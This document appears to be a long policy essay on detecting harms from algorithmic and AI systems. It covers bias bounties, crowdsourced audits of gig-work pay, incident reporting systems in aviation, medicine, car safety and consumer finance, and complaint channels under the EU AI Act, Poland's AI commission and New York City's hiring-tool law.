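A bias bounty pays people for the problems they find, which neither Mozilla nor the union did. It is modelled on the bug bounty for security flaws. In 2021 Twitter published the code of its cropping model and offered prizes for demonstrations of harm. The winner, Bogdan Kulynych, received $3,500. He generated artificial faces and altered them step by step until the model scored them as more interesting. The changes often made the faces younger, slimmer or lighter-skinned. Users who swapped pictures of politicians could not have isolated those features.

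Bounty prizes attract skilled people, but they also give competitors a reason to keep promising suspicions to themselves, which removes the shared interpretation that DeVos and colleagues found useful. Like other kinds of flaw disclosure, bounties suit faults that one person can demonstrate, and they rarely combine reports into an overall picture of the system.

Dai and colleagues name a 2022 design by Ira Globus-Harris and colleagues as a rare exception. A participant submits a group for which the model works badly and a better model for that group. The organiser tests the new model on data the participant has not seen. If the group makes up a share p of all cases and the new model lowers the group's error rate by d, using the new model for that group lowers the overall error rate by p × d. The organiser accepts the submission if p × d is at least a threshold ε. If ε is 0.5 percentage points,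 a model with an initial error rate of 10% can have at most 20 accepted improvements, because the error rate cannot fall below zero.

The threshold determines which groups are worth a hunter's time. Suppose 5% of the bank's applicants have several employers, and a new model cuts their error rate by 20 percentage points. The overall gain is 1 point, so the submission passes. If a group makes up 1% of applicants, a cut of 40 points produces an overall gain of only 0.4 points and the submission fails, although each member of that group was worse off. A lower threshold would help, but the organiser would then need more test data to tell small improvements from chance. At any threshold, the bank could not score the submissions properly because it has no repayment outcomes for the applicants it refused.

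### Audits of generative AI

Chatbots and image generators are harder to audit by swapping one input for another, because the same request can produce a different output each time. If an image generator shows a man in 80% of its pictures of doctors, auditors can't learn that rate from a single picture. Fifty pictures would let them estimate it with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. Auditors also have to decide which requests matter, because people could make an unlimited number of them.

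*MonitrLLM* (2026) presents a system that lets a community collect its members' ordinary conversations with language models. Participants also record what they were trying to do and whether they think it worked, and the community can compare results by group and by theme. For example, a teacher who asked for a fractions worksheet can add that half her class could not read the instructions. Because that information comes only from her, the method misses any such problem she doesn't notice.

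Some communities may need their own auditing tools. *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026) describes work with educators in Hawai'i to design AI auditing tools around their community and the harms it experiences. Companies often recruit user testers through crowdworking platforms, which may not produce the most useful results. A local teacher is more likely than a crowdworker elsewhere to notice that a chatbot has invented the history of a Hawaiian place name. Findings from such an audit would be hard to generalise, but a school deciding whether to use the chatbot may not need general findings.

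### Who volunteers and who benefits

Companies often object that volunteers are not typical. FairFare's first 45 drivers came from a union's mailing list, its WhatsApp group and the local airport, so they may have been unusually dissatisfied or unusually experienced. A larger sample does not by itself resolve this objection. Gridwise, which sells an earnings app to drivers, analyzed about a billion tasks and found that average platform fees rose by about 33% in 2025. Uber dismissed Gridwise's data as coming from "a very small fraction" of workers (Shibu, 2026, *Uber and Lyft Got Pricier Last Year*).

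Auditors can answer that some claims don't need a typical sample. One verified ride with an 80% take rate proves that such rides exist. Other claims can rest on random assignment, as in Mozilla's button experiment, and researchers can partly correct a sample by weighting it. Uber's objection is reasonable when the claim is about an average, though it would be stronger if Uber published the complete figures. *Unpacking Uber & Lyft's Predatory 'Take Rates'* (2025), from the worker advocacy group NELP, says Uber stopped including its global take rate in quarterly reports to shareholders at the start of 2025.

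A second objection is that audits rely on valuable unpaid work from people who can least afford to give it away. Calacci and colleagues acknowledge that researchers can burden communities by asking them to produce data, and that gig workers are wary after so many studies. Researchers can reduce the work, as FairFare did by replacing screenshots with automatic collection. They can also give participants something useful. In Seattle, a driver whom a company has wrongly removed can claim compensation only if she can show her earnings for the previous twelve weeks, and FairFare prints that record for her. Researchers could also pay people for their time, which would not act as a bounty as long as the payment did not depend on what they found.

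People may also take part in an audit without influencing it, because companies and researchers often choose the subject and method before asking users to look for harms. The Colorado drivers had more say, because they chose the subject and rejected a method that endangered their jobs. Yet the researchers controlled the full dataset and wrote the reports, and the union wanted data that supported its case. When the average take rate turned out lower than its members believed, organisers looked for other evidence. Campaigns normally do this, but an audit designed to serve a union still needs a published method so that others can check the results the union would prefer not to use.

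### Access to data and money

Companies can block an audit by cutting off access. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising with a browser extension that volunteers had installed. Facebook said it was protecting its users' privacy. Auditors reply that volunteers are allowed to share what they see on their own screens.

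FairFare's dependence on Argyle carries a similar risk. Argyle did not supply the passenger's price for Lyft rides, so the researchers could study only Uber. Uber could restrict access in future, and a court could order the researchers to disclose who took part. To limit the harm, the researchers store names separately from trip records and let drivers delete their data. British drivers have a firmer legal basis for obtaining their data, but Calacci and colleagues report that platforms failed to comply with requests from Worker Info Exchange, which was pooling drivers' data.

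Money is the other constraint. A grant can pay for a browser extension, but somebody has to repair it whenever the company changes its website, usually after the grant has ended. UberCheats, for example, did not last. FairFare also began with a grant, and by December 2025 it held data on four million rides from more than a thousand accounts. Its partners have a continuing use for the data, and unions can in principle pay for such work from members' dues. Regulators could also cover the cost. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Technical methods for regulatory inspection of algorithmic systems* (2021) includes crowdsourced audits among six methods that regulators could use to inspect online platforms.

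FairFare's lead researcher hopes companies will release the data themselves and make the tool unnecessary. Colorado's law partly achieves this, since drivers no longer have to ask passengers what they paid. But each driver sees data only for her own rides, so someone still has to collect it from enough drivers to reveal a pattern.

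## Reporting systems in aviation, medicine, car safety and consumer finance

Volunteer audits often end when their grant funding runs out, but US government agencies run permanent reporting systems, some of them decades old, for flights, medicines, cars and financial services. The agencies did not design these systems for AI, but the one for cars has received more than a thousand complaints about driver-assistance software that braked for no apparent reason.

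Two papers have looked for features of such systems that an AI reporting channel could copy. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues) surveys eleven reporting systems, and *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) reviews nine industries. The table shows how the four systems in this section work.

| | Aviation | Medicine | Car safety | Consumer finance |
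|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Aviation staff, voluntarily | Patients and doctors, mostly voluntarily; manufacturers, by law | Owners, voluntarily; manufacturers, by law | Customers, voluntarily |
| Protection or reward | Confidentiality and limited relief from penalties | Protection from civil liability for voluntary reports | A free repair if there is a recall | A reply from the company |
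| Who receives reports | NASA | The drug regulator, and for vaccines also the public health agency | The road-safety regulator | The consumer finance regulator, which forwards them |
| How patterns emerge | Specialists read the reports | Officials look for unusually frequent reactions | Investigators compare complaints with company records | Mostly case by case, with some wider analysis |
| Possible action | Safety alerts | Further studies, warnings, withdrawal | Investigation, recall | A remedy from the company, sometimes enforcement |

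### Aviation: why NASA receives the reports

In December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early while approaching Washington's Dulles airport and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but there was no channel for passing the warning to other airlines.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) began the following year. Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics can use it to report hazards and mistakes, including those that hurt nobody. According to Wei and Heim, it has received more than two million reports.

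The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates US aviation, but it asked the space agency NASA to run ASRS. A pilot who has strayed from her assigned altitude has probably broken a rule, and reporting it to the FAA would mean admitting it to the body that can suspend her licence. NASA does not regulate airlines and cannot punish her. Wei and Heim add that a regulator may be reluctant to invite reports that reflect badly on its own work.

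The pilot also gets some protection if she sends NASA a report within ten days. The FAA can still record the violation, but it will not fine her or suspend her licence, provided the violation was inadvertent, involved no crime or accident, and was her first in five years. This is narrower than the immunity from FAA enforcement that Gailmard and colleagues describe. A report still works as insurance, so she has a selfish reason to write one even about a mistake that nobody else noticed.

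NASA removes names and other identifying details before it publishes a report. The system is confidential but not anonymous, because NASA initially knows who submitted each report. Its analysts, many of them former pilots and controllers, can therefore call the person to ask what happened. Wei and Heim (2025) point out in the longer version of their paper that anonymous reports can make such follow-up impossible.

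NASA can alert the FAA or a manufacturer to a hazard but cannot order them to fix it. Wei and Heim credit ASRS with regular feedback on hazards and with information that no other source provided, but in explaining its success they do not name any procedure that changed because of its reports. Such a change would be hard to trace to ASRS because the FAA also learns from accident investigations and runs at least eight voluntary programmes of its own. There is better evidence that people are willing to report to ASRS than there is about how many accidents it has prevented.

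NASA runs a similar system for railways, but it has largely failed. Only 23 of about 800 US railway companies joined, and some of those later left because they thought it ineffective. Railway staff can report only if their employer has joined, whereas pilots can report to NASA without their airline's approval.

### Medicine: voluntary reports and legal duties

Doctors, patients and manufacturers report suspected side effects to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which keeps them in the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS). The FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) jointly run the equivalent system for vaccines, VAERS. An adverse event is any harm that follows a treatment, whatever its cause, so a patient can report one without proving that the treatment caused it.

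Drug manufacturers must report adverse events to FAERS, the FDA's database, while doctors and patients can choose to. For vaccines, which have a separate system called VAERS, US law has required doctors since the 1980s to report listed events after routine vaccinations, and manufacturers must also report the adverse events they learn of. Gailmard and colleagues understate these duties when they class VAERS as voluntary, with some duties for doctors during emergencies.

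Legal duties to report matter because a manufacturer hears from doctors all over the country and has commercial reasons to keep quiet. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that device manufacturers submit 90% of the reports in the FDA's MedWatch programme, as legally required. For voluntary reporters, the main incentive is protection from lawsuits. Wei and Heim also cite a survey of healthcare providers in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports were protected from disclosure in court.

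Dai and colleagues say that many side effects were first discovered through VAERS. A well-known example involves RotaShield, a rotavirus vaccine that the FDA licensed in August 1998. By July 1999, VAERS had received 15 reports of vaccinated infants with intussusception, a condition in which one part of the bowel slides into another. Cases had also occurred in the trials, but too few to settle whether the vaccine was responsible. The CDC recommended that doctors suspend use of RotaShield, and the manufacturer withdrew it in October after further studies supported the link.

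Fifteen reports were enough to prompt action because intussusception is rare, has a definite diagnosis and mostly appeared within days of a dose. A doctor who saw one case could suspect the vaccine, whereas a loan officer who sees one unjust refusal has much less evidence of its cause.

The reports did not have to prove the link by themselves, either. VAERS can collect unverified suspicions because officials can check them against other data, such as the CDC's Vaccine Safety Datalink. The Datalink uses health records from several medical organisations, so it includes people who never reported anything. Researchers can use it to compare vaccinated people with others, and Gailmard and colleagues cite evidence that continuous analysis of these records makes detection faster and more powerful.

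Outsiders can also find problems. RADAR, an academic project begun in 1998, investigated individual cases and found reactions to cancer drugs and anticoagulants that neither the clinical trials nor the official reporting systems had detected. Its findings led to FDA warnings and changes to drug labels. Such work is easier when the government publishes its data, as the FDA does with FAERS.

### Car safety: complaints about unexpected braking

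Car owners can complain directly to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Under a law passed in 2000, manufacturers must also send it information about possible defects, injuries and deaths. If investigators see a worrying pattern in these reports, NHTSA opens a preliminary evaluation. It may then conduct an engineering analysis and press for a recall.

In late 2021 and early 2022, owners of Tesla's Model 3 and Model Y complained that their cars had braked suddenly with nothing in the way, a problem widely known as phantom braking. On 16 February 2022 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened a preliminary evaluation of cars from model years 2021 and 2022. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2022) lists 354 complaints and an estimated 416,000 vehicles, with no known crashes or injuries. The agency later recorded that it had opened the case in response to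 a review of owner complaints about "L2" driver-assistance systems, which can steer, brake and accelerate while the driver supervises.

By 4 May 2022, when NHTSA (2022) wrote to Tesla to demand information, it had 758 reports, more than twice as many as eleven weeks earlier. Much of the increase probably came from news coverage of the investigation, from which owners learned that others had the same problem and that there was somewhere to report it, rather than from the cars getting worse.

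The agency asked Tesla to update its answers in July 2024 and closed the investigation on 29 June 2026, after more than four years. By then the investigation covered 695,000 vehicles. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) lists 1,182 complaints to the agency and 25,731 incidents from the manufacturer, for a total of 25,900 after removing overlaps. It still lists no crashes, fires or injuries.

These totals allow a rare comparison between public complaints and a company's own records. Tesla's list was about 22 times as long as NHTSA's. The two lists add up to 26,913 incidents, but the overall total is only 25,900, so at least 1,013 incidents must be on both. That means at least 86% of the incidents in the public complaints were also in Tesla's records. Tesla could have found most of these incidents without the complaints, but the complaints gave NHTSA a reason to ask Tesla about the problem.

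According to The BRAKE Report's *NHTSA closes Tesla phantom braking probe* (2026), the agency cited a fall in reports, from 45 incidents in 2024 to three since the start of 2026, and the absence of any pattern of collision risk or cars leaving their lane. The falling count is weak evidence by itself. Tesla may have fixed the fault with a software update over the internet, but owners may also have grown used to the braking or stopped using the feature. The absence of crashes among some 25,900 incidents is more persuasive, because it does not depend on whether owners still complain.

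Gailmard and colleagues praise NHTSA's rule that developers of automated driving systems must submit crash data within a day. Such a rule is useful for serious harm, but a system that collected only crash reports would have missed the braking problem, because there were no crashes to report and only the owners could say that the braking frightened them.

The duties placed on companies also need clear wording. Wei and Heim cite research on earlier NHTSA investigations in which manufacturers exploited unclear rules about which documents they had to hand over. The manufacturers denied that defects existed or affected safety, and one later recalled its vehicles for the fault it had disputed.

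### Consumer finance: complaints sent to the company

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) accepts complaints about banks, lenders, debt collectors and credit reporting companies. Its system is the closest of the four to the loan example. An applicant whom a bank refused could complain to the Bureau, which would forward her complaint to the bank, and the bank must respond. Until August 2026 she could also agree to let the Bureau publish her account. The bank had 15 days to respond before publication, according to Common Dreams' *In Gift to Abusive Wall Street Firms*.

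This routing gives customers a good reason to file complaints. Christine Hines of the National Association of Consumer Advocates, quoted in the same article, says that nearly six million people have received some relief, such as money back or a corrected credit report. But a bank can correct one applicant's income without checking whether its model gets other applicants' incomes wrong.

Dai and colleagues therefore contrast the database with VAERS, where officials look for patterns across reports. As far as they know, insights from the complaints have not led to enforcement or legislation. They do not attribute this to the data, because several academic studies have found worrying trends in it.

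The Bureau, by contrast, says in its annual complaint reports that it uses complaints to assess risks at companies and to set priorities for its own work. ProPublica's *The Federal Agency That's Supposed to Protect Consumers* also describes federal investigators and regulators using the complaints to spot problems. If these descriptions are right, Dai and colleagues' statement is too strong as a claim that complaints played no part in enforcement. But the use of complaints to set priorities doesn't show that a pattern in them led to any particular case, and neither account establishes that such a pattern obliged the Bureau to act.

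Complaints helped ProPublica reporters find a lending business owned by a Wisconsin tribe, which charged some borrowers annual rates of 600% or more. A few months after they published the story, the tribe settled a lawsuit by Minnesota's attorney general. The tribe denied the allegations but agreed to stop lending in Minnesota and to forgive residents' outstanding loans there. The timing does not prove that the story caused the settlement.

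### The complaint database in 2026

The database is now a poor source of signals. The Bureau received 1.6 million complaints in 2023, 3.2 million in 2024 and 6.6 million in 2025 (Berry, *CFPB will no longer publish consumer complaint narratives*). Over four million of the 2025 complaints concerned credit bureaus. In June 2026 the Bureau announced changes to its complaint portal, citing abuse by credit repair firms and social media influencers (Berry, 2026, *CFPB makes changes to complaint portal, citing abuse*).

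Mondaq's *Consumer Complaint Narratives, Controversial From The Start* (2026) suggests that AI tools may also have helped people send more complaints. It notes that the Federal Trade Commission, which runs another large complaint database, has not seen similar growth. If consumers had suffered four times as many problems, the FTC's count would probably have risen too. A count that quadruples in two years for such reasons does not measure harm, and the added volume makes genuine complaints harder to find.

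On 14 August 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) announced that it would stop publishing consumers' written accounts of their complaints and its charts of complaint data. It called the accounts unverified and one-sided, and said that publishing them had little use and could mislead people. National Law Review's *CFPB Ends Publication of Consumer Complaint Narratives and Data Visualizations* (2026) adds that some customers had named the wrong company. Customers can still complain, companies must still respond, and the public can still see the categories and numbers of complaints.

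The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau is right that complainants are not a representative sample. The people who report to the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) are not representative either, yet the government publishes their reports with warnings about what can be concluded from them. Complainants' written accounts are also the part of the Bureau's database that could reveal a new problem. The category "credit denied" would cover both an applicant with too much debt and a care worker whose income the bank's model counted at half its value, and only the written accounts would show the difference.

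### Seven choices for an AI reporting system

Wei and Heim describe a reporting system by seven design dimensions. Applied to the bank's loan model, they might lead to the following choices.

| Dimension | Options | A possible choice for the loan model |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Safety learning or accountability | Accountability for applicants' reports, learning for staff reports |
| Who submits and receives reports | Users, victims, employees, companies, governments and others | Applicants and loan officers report to a body outside the bank |
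| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Rights, since the harm is an unjust refusal |
| How far the risk has materialised | Hazard, situation, near miss or harm | Near misses and harm |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Voluntary for individuals, mandatory for the bank once it confirms a fault |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential, so that investigators can ask for payslips |
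| Action afterwards | Sharing or disclosing information, audit, regulatory action | An audit once enough similar reports arrive |

The policy goal constrains most of the other choices. Learning depends on people admitting mistakes, which they are less likely to do if the recipient can fine them. Wei and Heim find that few systems pursue both learning and accountability, and suggest that separate systems may be necessary. Loan officers might describe their own mistakes to a body like NASA, while an applicant who was refused a loan would probably prefer one that can compel the bank to answer.

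Near misses are a good reason to have the learning channel. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, less than 1% of reported incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none. When a physician corrects a wrong dose in a note drafted by an AI scribe, that is also a near miss, and the vendor could learn as much from it as from an error that harmed a patient.

Gailmard and colleagues recommend combining mandatory and voluntary reporting. Developers would at first have to report only a narrow set of severe events, such as critical safety failures or security breaches. Everyone else could report less serious harm. Gailmard and colleagues fear that broad duties would overwhelm agencies with poor reports, and the CFPB's experience partly supports that concern.

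A narrow list, however, cannot include failures that nobody has thought of. The sycophantic ChatGPT update might not have met any definition of a severe event until somebody had come to harm. Gailmard and colleagues acknowledge that an early focus on severe events could leave out existing problems such as bias, so the refused care workers would have to rely on the voluntary part of the system. That part needs an open question asking people what happened, as well as boxes for the harms the designers expected.

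Companies may also use narrow definitions to avoid reporting. Some US states exempted thefts of encrypted data from their breach-reporting laws, and companies then did not report such thefts even when the criminals had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%, according to research cited by Wei and Heim.

People's habits also affect where a reporting channel should be. In a European Commission poll cited in Wei and Heim's longer version, 81% of consumers who had reported a faulty product had told the retailer or service provider, 26% the manufacturer and only 10% a government agency. A refused applicant will likewise complain to the bank, not to the company that built its model. Unless the bank passes the complaint on, neither the developer nor the regulator will learn of it. Gailmard and colleagues would use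 existing agencies where possible, for example by sending reports of medical AI failures to the FDA. People would then not have to work out which regulator deals with AI, but the agencies would still need to tell one another about problems with a model that several industries use.

### Untrained reporters, changing software and hidden harm

Pilots spend years learning what a normal flight looks like, and their profession expects them to report departures from it. Most people who deal with AI have no such training. They may not know that software made a decision, or what it should have done. Gailmard and colleagues accept that reports are useful only if people can recognise a reportable event, and recommend clear criteria and simple forms. Physicians who check an AI scribe's notes are in much the same position as pilots, but a person who asks a chatbot about an illness may be relying on it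 because she cannot judge the answer herself.

Wei and Heim also doubt that AI developers would cooperate as airlines do. Developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share details of their models and training data. Some of the FAA's other voluntary programmes work in partnership with labour unions, which hardly exist in the AI industry. A regulator that tried to copy the FAA's close relations with airlines could also end up serving the companies it regulates.

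Software creates a further difficulty because it can change while reports are still coming in. A batch of vaccine stays the same, so officials can add July's reports to June's. Suppose a chatbot's fault produces five reports a week and investigators need 20 to distinguish it from chance. They will have enough in four weeks if the model stays the same, but if the developer replaces it every week and each version fails differently, they will never have more than five reports about the same fault. The form should therefore record the date and, if possible, the version. Few users know the version, but the developer could attach it automatically. Investigators could then combine reports across versions when the fault appears to be the same.

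They would also need to know how many people used each version. NHTSA knew roughly how many Teslas its investigation covered, and the CDC knows roughly how many doses doctors have given. Normally only the company has such figures for a commercial chatbot, and Gailmard and colleagues say that regulators need access to them.

More users and better forms will not help a reporting system detect harm that its victims cannot see. A driver feels her car brake, and a parent notices that a baby is ill, even if neither knows the cause. But a woman whose job application was wrongly ranked at the bottom by a recruitment system hears only that the employer chose somebody else. She doesn't know there is an error to report, so an overseer would have to find it in the employer's records or by reviewing a random sample of rejected applications.

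## Official complaint channels for AI

A rejected job applicant who suspects that software was involved can complain to a public authority in some places, such as the European Union under the AI Act and New York City under a local law on hiring algorithms. What her complaint achieves depends on what she can find out and on which rules already apply.

### What Article 85 gives a complainant

Article 85 of the AI Act lets any person or organisation with grounds to believe that somebody has infringed the Act complain to a market surveillance authority, a public body that checks whether products on the market follow EU rules. Dziennik.pl's *Algorytm odmówił pracy, kredytu lub świadczenia* (2026) explains that people can complain about how a bank, an employer or a public body used a system on them, even if they are not customers of the company that built it. They don't need to know the name of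 the model or which article of the Act applies. The piece advises them to keep the decision, screenshots and a note of the app version, and to mention if the result changed when they altered one detail or if somebody in a similar position got a different answer. Care workers who had compared their refusal letters through a union would have that last kind of evidence.

Organisations can also file complaints, so a nonprofit that had collected fifty similar refusals could submit them together and show the authority the pattern.

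Under the text reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 85 Right to lodge a complaint with a market surveillance authority* (2024), complaints "shall be taken into account" in market surveillance, and each authority handles them under its own procedures. The article does not promise complainants a ruling or a correction in their own cases. If a bank's model denies someone a loan, for example, her complaint could lead the authority to force a change in the model and still leave her without the loan. She would have to appeal to the bank or claim damages separately.

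### The AI Office's complaints tool

National authorities supervise most AI systems. The European AI Office supervises some directly and has its own online complaint form for them. These are mainly systems built by the developer of the underlying model, such as ChatGPT, and systems within very large platforms and search engines, such as Facebook and Google Search. Consumers and public-interest groups can use the form because complainants need no professional connection to the company, as Latvijas Banka points out.

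Complainants using the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* give their name and contact details, the country where the incident happened and a detailed description of the alleged infringement. They can write in any official EU language and attach documents. They receive a reference number, and the AI Office tells them if the matter falls outside its remit. If they have agreed in advance, the Office may pass the complaint to a national market surveillance authority or a body that protects fundamental rights.

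A chatbot user who files a complaint cannot stay anonymous, unlike staff who use the whistleblower tool. This may deter someone whose evidence is a month of intimate conversations with the chatbot.

Complainants can easily choose the wrong authority. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* notes that the tool lists fewer exceptions to the Office's remit than the amended Act contains. For example, the tool omits the exception that leaves systems provided by financial institutions to national authorities. A customer complaining about her bank's own chatbot could read the instructions carefully and still complain to the Office by mistake. She would then have to start again unless she had consented to a referral.

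The form also excludes complaints about other EU laws, national laws, and Articles 53 to 55 of the AI Act, which set out the duties of companies that develop general-purpose models. A ChatGPT user can therefore use the form to complain about ChatGPT as a system, but not to allege that OpenAI failed to assess the risks of the model behind it. The sycophantic update of April 2025 came from the model's training, so users who wanted to report such a fault through the form today would have to connect it to a rule about systems.

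### The channel for downstream providers

Only downstream providers, meaning companies that build an AI system on someone else's general-purpose model, have the right to complain about model developers. A firm that sold hospitals an AI scribe based on another company's model would qualify, but a hospital that only used the scribe would not.

Article 89(2) gives downstream providers the right to complain so that they can help the AI Office monitor model developers effectively, according to the European Commission's *Recital 162*. Downstream providers are well placed to help because they know whether they received the model information that Articles 53 to 55 entitle them to. The same articles require model developers to have a copyright policy and to publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most advanced models must also evaluate them, reduce systemic risks and report serious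 incidents.

Filing a complaint takes more legal work than filling in the public form. Under *Article 89*, the firm must identify the model developer's point of contact, describe the facts, name the provisions concerned and explain why it thinks the developer broke them. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) adds that the firm must show that it qualifies, sign the form and send it by email. The firm can't file anonymously.

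That last condition may discourage complaints. According to PPC Land, the Commission keeps personal data from these complaints for ten years after it closes a file, and the accused company can gain access to the file to defend itself. The scribe firm would be accusing a supplier it needs for its product. Like an employee considering whether to report her manager, it has to weigh the fault against a relationship it relies on, and it may prefer to negotiate or switch to another model.

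### What a complaint can allege before December 2027

A complaint under the AI Act has to allege a breach of the Act. For high-risk uses such as credit scoring, the Act sets requirements on matters like data quality, accuracy and human oversight. A bank's model that records only half of a care worker's income might well breach these requirements, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027, so the bank cannot breach them yet.

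Michał Jackowski, who leads international cooperation for an AI working group at Poland's digital ministry, told TVN24 in *Od dzisiaj można składać skargi na AI* that people will not really be able to complain about AI in education, credit, insurance and hiring until the Act fully applies. For now, complaints mainly concern banned practices and the newer transparency duties. According to Wprost, people can already report, for example, an employer who uses software to detect emotions in call-centre recordings or someone who fails to label a deepfake.

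The table applies these rules to four problems in late 2026.

| Problem | Where to complain | Rules that apply |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot built on its developer's own model does not disclose that it is an AI | AI Office | Transparency duties, since August 2026 |
| An employer analyses the emotions of call-centre staff | National AI authority | Ban, since February 2025 |
| A model developer withholds documentation from a firm that builds on its model | AI Office, through the downstream channel | Duties of model developers, since August 2025 |
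| A bank's model records half of an applicant's income | Data-protection or financial authority | Data-protection, consumer and credit law, until the high-risk duties apply |

The postponement will also distort early complaint figures. If an AI authority receives few valid complaints about credit in 2026, the main reason will be that the relevant duties do not apply yet, so a large increase in 2028 would not necessarily mean that credit models had become worse.

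### Poland's AI commission

The AI Act lets national authorities decide how they handle complaints, so a complainant's position depends partly on her country. Poland created a Commission for the Development and Safety of Artificial Intelligence, known as KRiBSI, which has accepted complaints since 28 October 2026.

The Polish act, published in the official journal Dziennik Ustaw, requires a complainant to name or describe the system, set out the facts and explain why she thinks somebody has infringed the AI Act or the Polish act. She should name the company if she can identify it. She files electronically, or on paper if she has no other way. A wrong decision by an AI system, such as a mistaken refusal, is not in itself unlawful. TVN24 mentions wrong decisions as something people can complain about, but this is true only if the decision involved a breach.

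KRiBSI must consider every complaint, its chair Pamela Krzypkowska told Rzeczpospolita. It opens formal proceedings only if it finds that a breach may have occurred. The company then becomes a party to the proceedings, but the complainant does not, so KRiBSI does not serve the complainant with the order opening the case. Proceedings may last no more than six months from the day the company receives that order. This limit does not include the time KRiBSI spends on the complaint beforehand.

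KRiBSI's powers over the company are much stronger than the complainant's rights. Its inspectors can demand documents, correspondence and access to computer systems, including cloud services the company uses. Unlike the nonprofit in the earlier loan example, KRiBSI could therefore check a bank's model directly, once the high-risk duties give it grounds to inspect it.

If KRiBSI has a well-founded suspicion during proceedings, it can warn the company and tell it to block or correct the system or to inform the people affected. The company has 21 days to report what it has done. If it has done nothing, KRiBSI can order it to inform those people and can publish that it ignored the warning. This power is useful for collecting reports as well as punishing companies, because people who learn that a faulty system handled their case can check the result.

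Once KRiBSI has established a breach, it can order the company to remove the effects within 14 days, unless the two have reached a settlement. If a system poses an immediate risk to life, health, safety or fundamental rights, KRiBSI can order the operator to stop using the system or withdraw it, after proceedings of no more than seven days.

KRiBSI must also keep a register of complaints, according to INFOR.PL's *Ustawa o systemach sztucznej inteligencji* (2026). The register could help staff notice when several complaints concern the same model. Complainants may describe a system without naming it, so someone will have to work out which product each one means.

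In October 2026 KRiBSI had six people to do all this, including the chair. Justyna Duszyńska-Cichy, a director at the digital ministry, gave that number at a conference and said the law had assumed several dozen, according to Wprost. Her department will help with complaints, especially on legal questions, and she said they were not worried about a flood of them. Poland's data-protection office received 12,986 complaints in 2025, almost 5,000 more than the year before, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Prezes UODO na półmetku kadencji. Pora na walkę deepfake’ami* (2026). If KRiBSI received a tenth as many, each of the six would have more than 200 a year to handle.

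Besides handling complaints, KRiBSI answers companies' questions about how the law applies to their plans. A company pays 150 zlotys and should normally get an answer within 30 days. If KRiBSI misses the deadline, the company's own interpretation counts as correct and protects it from penalties. The articles on complaints set no similar consequence for delay, so a short-staffed KRiBSI has a good reason to answer companies first.

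### New York City's experience with complaints

New York City has relied on complaints to enforce Local Law 144 since July 2023. The law covers software that scores or ranks job candidates and strongly influences an employer's decision. Employers must have an independent auditor test such a tool for race and sex bias every year, publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about its use. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law and can impose penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day. The law gives job seekers no right to sue.

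In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the Department's work between July 2023 and June 2025. The Comptroller called the enforcement system "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

New York City's Local Law 144, which covers AI hiring tools, drew few complaints. More than a year after enforcement began, a Department spokesperson said the agency had received none, according to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). It received two during the two years covered by the audit, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a vendor's guide to the law.

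The auditors tested the channel by calling 311, the city's general information line, with complaints about hiring tools. RiskTemplate reports that only three of the 12 calls went to the right department. Operators sent eight callers to the state labour department and told one to complain to the employer. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* (Timko and Schmidt) adds that the city did not record most of the test calls as complaints about hiring tools, and that its website gave no clear instructions for filing one.

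Bad routing alone does not explain the low count, however. If every complainant phoned 311 and a quarter got through, two complaints would mean about eight attempts. That success rate comes from only twelve test calls, so the true rate might be much lower, but even one in twenty would mean only about 40 attempts in two years, in a city with millions of workers. Most of the missing complaints must never have been attempted.

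The auditors also repeated the Department's check of 32 companies. The Department had found one problem, and the auditors found at least 17 potential violations. Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells bias audits, say these concerned the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the bias auditors, the data and methods, and how companies had published the results. None of the 17 is a confirmed violation, and one company may account for more than one of them.

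The 32 companies were also not typical employers, because the Department had taken them from Cornell University and American Civil Liberties Union lists of companies that had published a bias audit, and so had at least tried to comply. Neither check covered companies that used a hiring tool and published nothing, which is a more serious breach and harder to discover.

The Department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, and that limited resources forced it to rely mainly on complaints. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including those for clearer instructions and better tracking. It declined to study why so few people complain or to set up a process for finding violations without complaints. This is an odd choice, because a department that depends on complaints needs to know whether the low number it receives reflects actual compliance.

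### Why rejected applicants do not complain

Part of the explanation comes from *Null Compliance* (2024), for which 155 students acted as job seekers and checked 391 employers. They found 18 published bias audits and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers had not necessarily broken New York City's Local Law 144, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use identical software, and only one would have to publish an audit.

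Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools. When the students found no sign of compliance, the employer might have had no such tool, a tool the law didn't cover, or a tool that violated it, and an outsider could not tell which. The researchers call this "null compliance". They could measure how many employers visibly complied but not how many broke the law.

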